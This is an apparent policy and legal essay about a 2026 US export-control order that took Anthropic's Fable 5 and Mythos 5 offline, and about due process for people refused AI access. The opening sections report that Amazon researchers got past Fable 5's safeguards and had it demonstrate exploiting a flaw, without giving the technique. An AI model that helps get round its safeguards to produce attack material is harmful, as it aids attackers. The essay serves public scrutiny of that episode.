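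Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That Thursday, on a call with White House officials about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

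Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Either way, Anthropic left them up. It argued that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models.

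Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes from it. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person "wherever located", including its own foreign employees. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night after realising that the company would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

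### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account in a post the next day. He said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A US official later said the government had run its own tests.

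Anthropic gave a very different account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Over the next two weeks, it tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic reported that every model it tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

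Anthropic badly wanted its product back and chose the tests itself. But it named the models, three of which belong to other companies, so outsiders with the report could check its claim. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Other security experts wrote an open letter saying that rival models had the same weakness. Officials described the danger publicly but published no evidence of it.

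What Amazon demonstrated therefore added almost no marginal risk, but the government still had some reason to worry. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5, so someone who got past them might gain much more than someone who got past Opus 4.8's filters. An official who saw mild results on Thursday could reasonably have asked how much further the same technique would go within days.

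Anthropic replied that the technique reached only its safety margin. It said that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Yet a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first round of changes as inadequate. Both statements can be true, because a filter can be the best anyone has built and still have a weakness that its testers want fixed. But the official's account suggests that the government's specialists were more concerned than Anthropic's summary implies.

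The bypass barely counts as demonstrated capability, which falls between speculation and proven harm. Researchers had shown that Fable 5 would do something its maker meant to block, but not that it would give attackers anything they couldn't already get elsewhere.

### Other explanations for the order

The bypass also explains only half of the order, because it gives no reason to cut off Mythos 5. Selected partners received that model with its cybersecurity safeguards already lifted, so they had nothing to bypass.

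Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter. If that is true, it would be a much better reason to restrict Mythos 5 than a way around another product's filters. But the claim rests on an anonymous source who didn't identify the group, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the bypass and the export controls. If so, the company had no chance to respond to the suspicion in those talks.

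Many people suspected a worse motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order when it came out. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

The courts have since split over the Pentagon's conduct. In August, federal judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled in a separate case that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked that court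 to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Neither ruling was about the June order, and Judge Lin's finding shows only that retaliation is a real possibility. There is some evidence against retaliation, because Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure. OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 that month and gave it first to a short list of approved partners, although the government had requested this rather than ordered it, as it did with Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that Commerce could have ended much of the speculation by publishing its concerns and the steps that would satisfy them.

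### Can using a model count as exporting it?

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending certain dual-use items abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

BIS normally controls new items through published regulations. It can also send an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule on the same subject. According to Just Security, the letter to Anthropic was broader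 than any before it, because earlier ones typically dealt with particular foreign buyers.

The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed export doctrine. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats that as an export to China. The doctrine applies to foreign persons, a category that includes a Canadian programmer on a work visa but not American citizens or permanent residents.

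All this depends on someone having exported something. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, separates three things a control on an AI model might cover. The first is the model's weights, or parameters. Export law fits these best, but customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign staff at Anthropic, perhaps including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

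A control might instead cover the model's answers. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so an answer containing attack code might qualify. That argument could support controls on dangerous answers, but it is much harder to apply to a recipe or a history essay. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that Lutnick named the two models in his letter but did not mention particular outputs.

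Finally, the government might treat any use of the model as an export, as the order seems to have done. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable 5 user types a question and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 BIS said that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

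The government's best reply is that distillation could make using a model a slow way of taking it abroad, a risk Anthropic itself has often warned about. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient expert can reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one. The comparison is good, but it would be weaker if distilling a model turned out to be far easier than reconstructing a program.

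Congress had been considering the same gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein says the House felt this was necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered software that people use over the internet. The bill doesn't prove that the existing power was missing, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. But it had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter, so he couldn't rely on it.

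The letter relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by people or organizations from countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreign national and didn't say what military-intelligence use he had in mind. The second, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same part of the act, and if not, what entitled it to skip it.

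Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both had doubts about the legal authority. The essay called it "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein called it "plausible", but thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which provisions it cited. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who discussed the letter with Herrera and Nolan, said it was on "very shaky legal ground" and doubted that the rules were meant for publicly available AI systems. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech, which raises a constitutional problem.

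The order therefore looks defensible for employees who handled the weights but weak for nearly everyone else. Commerce had few better options. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the official control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. The president's separate power to impose sanctions doesn't cover "informational materials", which may well include a language model's output.

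### Eighteen days of controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first talks ended two days later without agreement. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many specialists think no developer can build such safeguards for any current model. The two sides kept talking, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique.

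On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) said the partners included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. A Commerce spokesman said the department had "worked diligently" to reach this point in just two weeks.

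According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that an exported item ends up with somebody who shouldn't have it. The letter also let the listed institutions and Anthropic give their foreign employees access. Commerce now accepted that a trusted employer could vouch for these people, whom it had treated two weeks earlier as too risky to use the model without a licence. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

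He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for someone to complain
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

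Only the first of these has much to do with the bypass. The dispute was about one product's filters, but Anthropic also made promises about models that didn't exist yet. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to wording seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Almost anything could count as a change of circumstances, so Anthropic has to launch its products knowing that the requirement could return at any time.

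In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions from a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He credited CAISI with the government's assessments of frontier models. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, so they could have reviewed a request from Anthropic to let a single Canadian use Fable 5. But the order that cut off access was an "is informed" letter, which doesn't need their approval.

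Kessler added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the supposedly voluntary process for sharing new models that the president set up on 2 June. A person familiar with the June events had already told Axios that the letter created "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to cross the White House after seeing it.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic didn't challenge the June order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable,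 and existential".

Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the president's emergency economic powers, and that it broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It wanted the judge to cancel the order and suspend it in the meantime, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Canadians gave Legion a direct complaint, since the order covered them because of their nationality. Its American staff had lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, and the government might have argued that this was Anthropic's problem.

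Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* before the argument took place, once Anthropic's models were available abroad again. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to her firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. "Without evidence" is an overstatement, because the government had Amazon's report and says it ran tests. But no judge has decided whether using a model counts as an export, and the department could claim again that it does. If it lifts each order within three weeks, a court may never rule on one.

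### Was it right to act so fast?

The people who made the decision on 12 June had some good reasons to hurry. Fable 5 was already on public sale, and anyone who knew about the bypass could be using it. Nobody could establish in an afternoon whether the bypass led to a few routine findings or to everything Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic could switch the model back on if the alarm proved false, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. Milder measures had also failed, according to the official account. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

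Anthropic bears some responsibility if that is what happened. A voluntary pause of two or three days would have lost it money and caused some embarrassment, but it would have given both sides time to run the tests they ended up running anyway. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block a frontier model when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, but he got neither the assessment nor the protection.

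So a short emergency halt to Fable 5 was probably defensible on what officials knew that Friday. The order they issued was much harder to defend, partly because of whom it barred. It excluded foreign nationals, who are about 95 per cent of the world's population and nearly all harmless, but not American criminals, for whom the bypass worked just as well. Officials seem to have used nationality because export law deals with foreigners, not because anyone had evidence that foreigners as such were the danger.

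Lutnick's remark that the shutdown was the goal makes this more awkward. If he wanted to remove the models from everyone, the order matched the threat better, since anyone might use the bypass, but he was using a power over exports to take a product away from Americans at home, which is not why Congress gave him that power. If he only wanted to stop foreigners, the order stayed within the law's purpose but matched the threat poorly.

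Milder measures were available too. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, so Commerce could have limited the order to those, although Anthropic already blocked users in China. For Mythos 5, it could have named the partners it distrusted, as it had apparently done weeks earlier with the telecommunications company, whose access Anthropic says it quickly cut off. And it could have asked Anthropic to send the affected kinds of security request to an older model and leave the rest of Fable 5 running, which is how the dispute ended. A precise classifier took two weeks to train, but Anthropic might have had a crude block ready much sooner, like the crude biology filter it had launched Fable 5 with.

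Officials say they tried something milder first. They asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but nobody could properly fix the flaw in 90 minutes, so in practice they were asking for withdrawal. That may be gentler on a company than a legal order with criminal penalties, but the company's users lose access to the model either way.

The shutdown also hindered people working on the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws, although the older models were still available. The freelance tester lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, along with everyone else. The partial return on 26 June didn't help her, because she had no listed American employer to vouch for her.

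The government's secrecy was partly excusable, because publishing the details of a working bypass would have shown attackers how to use it. Officials could fairly keep those details private until Anthropic had fixed the flaw, but that did not justify withholding the legal basis, the general nature of the threat or the conditions for lifting the order. They also owed some explanation of why they were stopping Fable 5 when weaker models already on sale to the public gave the same results. An administration official told Axios that no other model passed the threshold Mythos had set. That is a reason to worry about the underlying model, but the available evidence was about the filter added to it. The British Treasury lost the Bank Mellat case over the same kind of unexplained singling out.

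An order limited to Fable 5 that expired after, say, five days would have dealt with the emergency. To renew it, Commerce would have had to show its test results to Anthropic and to someone independent of both, and say what would end the restriction. By the fifth day Anthropic's engineers were already in Washington, and it would have been easy to find out whether Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing.

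## What procedure is owed to someone who is refused?

Any system that predicts misuse will refuse some people who would not have misused the capability, and they need a way to learn why and to show that the decision was a mistake. Due process is the procedure an authority owes someone before or after it imposes a loss, typically notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. How much of this a refused developer or user can demand depends on where they live and whether a government or a company refused them.

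### Eldridge's disability benefits

US courts usually use a test from a dispute over disability benefits to decide how much procedure the government owes. George Eldridge began receiving benefits in 1968. Four years later a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency already had enough evidence. The government stopped his payments, and he sued, arguing that it should have held a hearing first.

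In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the justices ruled against him by six votes to two. They said that courts should weigh:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
- the government's interest, including what those safeguards would cost.

Eldridge had a real interest in his income, but he would get back pay if he won later, and disability benefits don't depend on financial need. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on. The justices also thought mistakes were less likely in disability cases. Disability decisions rest mostly on medical evidence, which doctors can explain well in writing, while welfare decisions more often depend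 on whether officials believe someone.

Eldridge lost, but he had far more procedure than most refused AI users get. Before the payments stopped, he could read the agency's reasons, see his file and respond to it. Afterwards he could have had a full hearing and then gone to court. The user who failed OpenAI's verification learned only that the company couldn't verify his identity or that his account was ineligible. Predicting misuse is also more like deciding the welfare cases than the medical ones, because it often depends on whether a provider believes what someone says about her intentions.

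### A developer refused permission to release

If Congress required developers to get a licence before releasing a powerful model, an agency might refuse one. To claim a constitutional right to reasons or a hearing, the developer would first have to show that the refusal took away something it had a claim to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the case of David Roth, who taught at a state university on a one-year contract that the university didn't renew. The Supreme Court held that he was owed neither reasons nor a hearing, because he had no claim to the job beyond that year. People who already hold a licence have more protection. In 1971 the Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault.

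A developer whose model is already on sale therefore has a stronger claim to a hearing than one still waiting for approval. Mark and Scher suggest that licences could lapse unless renewed, which would spare the government "the burden of an indefinite entitlement". This would also weaken the developer's claim to a hearing each time a licence ran out, although losing its main product would hurt the company just as much then as in the middle of a licence.

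If the developer gets past this obstacle, the first two parts of the *Mathews* test favour it. The developer has spent heavily on the model and may have only a few months to sell it before a better one appears. The agency could easily make a mistake if it relied on tests the developer hadn't seen, and letting the developer respond takes little time. In June, Anthropic needed at most two weeks to check whether other companies' models found the same flaws as Fable 5 did.

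Even an enormous public interest is usually a better reason to postpone a hearing than to refuse one. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago officials to destroy food they considered unfit to eat, as long as the owner could sue afterwards. Mark and Scher expect courts to let officials act similarly fast against a model that poses an imminent danger. A hearing within a few days would still be very useful, because a developer can switch its model back on, whereas the owner of the destroyed food could at best get money.

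### A customer cut off by a government order

Customers have a weaker claim, because the government's order is addressed to someone else. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials decided that a nursing home no longer qualified for public payments, so its elderly residents would probably have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and the harm to them was indirect.

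Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, would have faced the same problem with its American staff. The order did cover its Canadian developers directly, but they worked from Canada, and the Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. That rule would also apply to the freelance security tester, who is neither American nor in the United States, even if a US agency had refused her by name.

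The government also doesn't have to hear everyone affected by a general rule. In 1915, the Supreme Court decided that Denver property owners weren't entitled to individual hearings when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in the city by 40%. They could complain to their elected representatives. The Commerce Department's order covering every foreign national looks like such a rule, but the department imposed it through a private letter to one company. Customers therefore got neither the individual hearing that people singled out can expect nor the public comment that usually precedes a rule.

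If a court did apply *Mathews* to a customer, more procedure would prevent some mistakes but not others. A customer that makes legal software could add little to a hearing on how dangerous a model is, but it knows who its employees are and what they use the model for. A right to apply for an exemption and get a quick written answer would let it supply that information with little burden on the government.

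### Why the Constitution doesn't bind OpenAI

The tester can't use *Mathews* against OpenAI or Anthropic. The US Constitution limits what governments do, so a private company that refuses a customer does not violate her constitutional right to due process, however unfairly it treats her. Lawyers call this the state action doctrine.

In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a private body can count as part of the government in a few situations: when it does something only governments have traditionally done, such as running elections, when the government compels it to take a particular action, or when the two act jointly. Selling access to AI is not a traditional government function, so the tester would have to show that the government compelled the refusal or took part in it.

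Regulation alone does not make a state responsible for a private business's decisions. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), patients in New York wanted notice and a hearing before private nursing homes moved them to less intensive care. The state regulated the homes closely and paid most of their patients' medical bills, but the Supreme Court held that it wasn't responsible for the transfers, because the homes and their doctors had used their own judgement. The state would have been responsible if it had coerced the homes or encouraged them so strongly that the decision was really the state's.

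By that standard, OpenAI's refusal of the tester is a private decision even if its staff talk to officials every week. It might become a government decision if an agency gave the company a list of people to exclude and threatened it with export controls for not complying. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June is harder to classify. The government only made a request, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

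People can also sue the officials who put pressure on a company. In the early 1960s a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated these letters as censorship, although distributors were legally free to ignore them. In 2024 the Court allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views on guns.

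But the Court also ruled that year, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, against plaintiffs who said officials had pressured social media companies to remove their posts. The companies had their own reasons for removing posts, and the plaintiffs couldn't show clearly enough that government pressure had caused particular removals or was likely to cause more. A refused AI user would have the same difficulty, because AI companies have good reasons of their own to restrict hacking tools, and an error message doesn't reveal whether an official was involved. These cases also concern free speech, so winning one might stop the pressure but wouldn't entitle the tester to a hearing from OpenAI.

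OpenAI could still use *Mathews* as a guide. The tester has a lot to lose, and her kind of work makes a mistake likely. OpenAI could reduce that risk with little effort by telling her which condition she failed and letting her send evidence to someone who can change the decision. If it must keep a warning sign secret, it can describe the sign in general terms.

### The no-fly list

Governments have long had to explain predictions of danger without revealing secret sources, mostly in cases involving suspected terrorists. The US no-fly list bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the country. To list someone, officials need only "reasonable suspicion" that he poses a threat of terrorism, so they can list people they think are probably harmless.

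Several US citizens and residents sued after airlines turned them away. One of them, Abdullatif Muthanna, set out from New York State on a 36-day journey by land and sea to visit his family in Yemen, but a ship's captain, on the advice of US customs officials, refused to take him. The government had a complaints programme, but in its replies it neither confirmed nor denied that a complainant was on the No Fly List.

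In her *Opinion and Order* (2014) in *Latif v. Holder*, the federal judge Anna Brown applied the *Mathews* test. The government argued that the plaintiffs could travel by other means. Brown replied that international air travel is more than a convenience, and that people can lose an important freedom without losing every way of exercising it. Companies make a similar argument to the government's when they tell refused users to try another model, although being unable to reach one's family is a far greater loss than being refused a model.

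Brown thought the risk of mistakes was high because officials needed little evidence and heard only one side. A traveller who doesn't know what officials suspect can't correct even a simple error, and a judge who reviews the file later sees the same one-sided record. Brown cited Rahinah Ibrahim, whom the government had put on the list in 2004 through human error. Officials soon removed her but didn't discover the mistake until 2013, and she had trouble travelling in the meantime.

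Brown accepted that the government had compelling reasons to prevent terrorism and protect secrets, but she still required it to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and to give reasons specific enough for them to answer with evidence. The government could give those reasons in an unclassified summary or show the secret ones to a lawyer with security clearance. It could withhold more, and sometimes everything, but only after considering the individual case and subject to review by a court.

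The government rewrote its procedure in 2015, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* (2016) found that the new version met most of Brown's requirements in principle. Four plaintiffs remained on the list and appealed, with declarations from two experts who knew of no reliable way to predict terrorism.

In *Kashem v. Barr*, the appeals court ruled against men who had challenged their placement on the No Fly List (Fisher, 2019). It held that reasonable suspicion was enough to list them and that they were not entitled to question witnesses at a live hearing. The court said people on the list should normally receive all the reasons and the original evidence, but it allowed the government to withhold secrets when necessary. The government gave one man a single sentence of explanation, which said it had concerns about the nature and purpose of his 2010 trip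 to Yemen. The court held that the procedure was adequate or that any error had made no difference. According to the ACLU (2019), which represented the men, prosecutors had never charged any of them with a crime, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

Congress had chosen to stop people who "may be" a threat, and the court accepted this as a reasonable way to divide the risk of mistakes. But if the experts were right, such a low standard will put many harmless people on the list. That makes their chance to respond more important, and they can say very little in response to a single vague sentence.

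The courts have required even less for people who want a licence. In 2004 a US appeals court allowed the government to revoke the American pilot certificates of two foreign pilots, Jifry and Zarie, as security risks. The evidence was secret, and the pilots said they couldn't rebut allegations they hadn't seen. The judges thought the pilots' interest in flying foreign aircraft abroad was minor compared with preventing an attack. The tester is more like these pilots than like Muthanna, because she wants permission to use a dangerous tool at work. Even so, *Opinion and Order* recounts that the pilots received notice, could reply in writing, and had a senior official reconsider the whole record.

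### Does lifting a restriction end the case?

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to help him get off the no-fly list if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused and later sued from Sweden. In 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the court to dismiss his case, arguing that his removal had resolved his complaint.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre continue his lawsuit over being put on the No Fly List, even though the government had since removed him. The government had said it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had, but it had not ruled out doing so if he behaved the same way again. To get a case dismissed because it has stopped the conduct at issue, a defendant must show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again, and this applies to governments as well as companies.

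*Fikre* makes it harder for officials to avoid judgment by withdrawing a restriction just before a court can consider it. When the Commerce Department lifted the June order, it reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. If Legion had continued its suit, it could have cited *Fikre* to argue that lifting the order had not ended the dispute.

### What Europe requires officials to disclose

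European courts have required more disclosure. In 2001 the EU froze the funds of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a UN committee had put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. When the EU decided in 2008 to keep his funds frozen, its officials had seen the committee's summary of its reasons but none of the evidence behind it.

In 2013 the EU's highest court set out what officials owe someone in Kadi's position. They must give him at least the summary of reasons, with individual, specific and concrete grounds, and consider his reply carefully. If he goes to court, they must show that at least one reason sufficient to support their decision is true, and he doesn't have to prove his innocence. Judges may look at secret evidence, but should consider how far they can trust it when he has had no chance to answer it. If officials won't show the evidence even to the judges, the court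 must decide without it. Kadi won because there was no evidence that he was involved in terrorism (Court of Justice of the European Union, *La Cour rejette les pourvois formés contre l'arrêt « Kadi II » du Tribunal*, 2013).

Under Britain's control orders, when the home secretary relied on secret evidence, the suspect got a "special advocate", a lawyer who could see that evidence and argue against it. But once the advocate had seen it, the two could not normally speak to each other. The advocate could still point out contradictions in the government's case, but usually could not ask the suspect whether he had an innocent explanation.

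The House of Lords ruled in 2009 that a suspect must receive enough information to give his special advocate effective instructions, even where national security is at stake, according to The Times' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009). The European Court of Human Rights had explained earlier that year that if the government alleges that someone attended a particular training camp between certain dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. If the government tells him only in general terms that he is dangerous, and the secret evidence decides the case, the procedure is unfair.

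The American explanation about Yemen would probably fail the British test, because it mentions a trip but not what the man allegedly did on it. The drawback of Britain's stricter rule is that a government that can't disclose enough may have to drop a restriction on someone who is dangerous.

AI companies have less need for secrecy than intelligence services do, because they rarely have informants to protect. A company that bans a security tester could tell her that her account was used on 3 March to request working attack code against a particular website. She could then show that the website's owner had hired her. If the notice mentioned only "high-risk activity", she wouldn't know what she had to explain. Giving her the details would reveal almost nothing about how the company's classifier works, and she already knows what she typed.

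### Prior restraint and film censors

A developer may be entitled to more procedure than *Mathews* requires if releasing a model counts as speech. American courts presume that prior restraints, government measures that stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information.

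Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes that have strong safeguards. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Maryland's law required the exhibitor to bring the case to court and didn't guarantee a quick decision. It held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove there that the film has no constitutional protection. That court must then decide promptly.

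Mark and Scher argue that requiring government approval before a developer releases a model or offers API access would be an administrative prior restraint. They support such a requirement and want to help lawmakers write rules that will survive in court. They draw on *Freedman* and later cases to recommend clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal.

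We don't know whether a court would treat such a requirement as a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people use models to produce. They doubt that it protects a model's weights, which are instructions for a machine. If they are right, a licence to publish weights restricts a tool for producing speech rather than speech itself. It might still be a prior restraint, because seventeenth-century England controlled what people could say partly by limiting who could run a printing press.

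It is also unclear whether the government would be regulating content. Film censors object to what a film shows, but an agency that tests a model for dangerous abilities may not care what opinions the model expresses. The Supreme Court doesn't require *Freedman*'s safeguards for content-neutral rules, such as a permit system for large events in a park. But Mark and Scher concede that testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would probably require examining particular text. A court might then require the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

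They think the government could often meet this standard. Their main example is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach listed terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve disputes. Officials didn't have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. The case supports restricting speech because of predicted harm, but the ban covered only help to organisations the government had already identified as terrorist, whereas a model licence would restrict what everyone can use, including the great majority who are harmless.

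The closest precedent involves export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish an encryption program's source code. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because officials had too much discretion and applicants couldn't get a court to review a refusal. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. But the June order had similar weaknesses, because it set no standard for granting a licence. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual kind of judicial review, so challengers are mostly limited to claiming that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

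Lawmakers would do well to adopt *Freedman*'s safeguards even if courts don't insist on them, because they make delay a problem for the government instead of the applicant. An agency that thinks a model is too dangerous would have to explain why to a judge by a deadline, and couldn't refuse permission by never answering. These safeguards would mainly help developers. A user could claim a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 for people who wanted foreign political mail, but she too could use that right only against the government.

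### The Digital Services Act

European law does impose procedural duties on private companies, so the tester would be better off if she lived in the EU. The Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries, including hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service must give a user clear and specific reasons when it removes her content or suspends her account because of it. It must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or term of service she broke, and how she can challenge the decision.

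Online platforms, which also make users' content public, have further duties. They must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to an automated system. A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding. The smallest companies are exempt from these platform duties.

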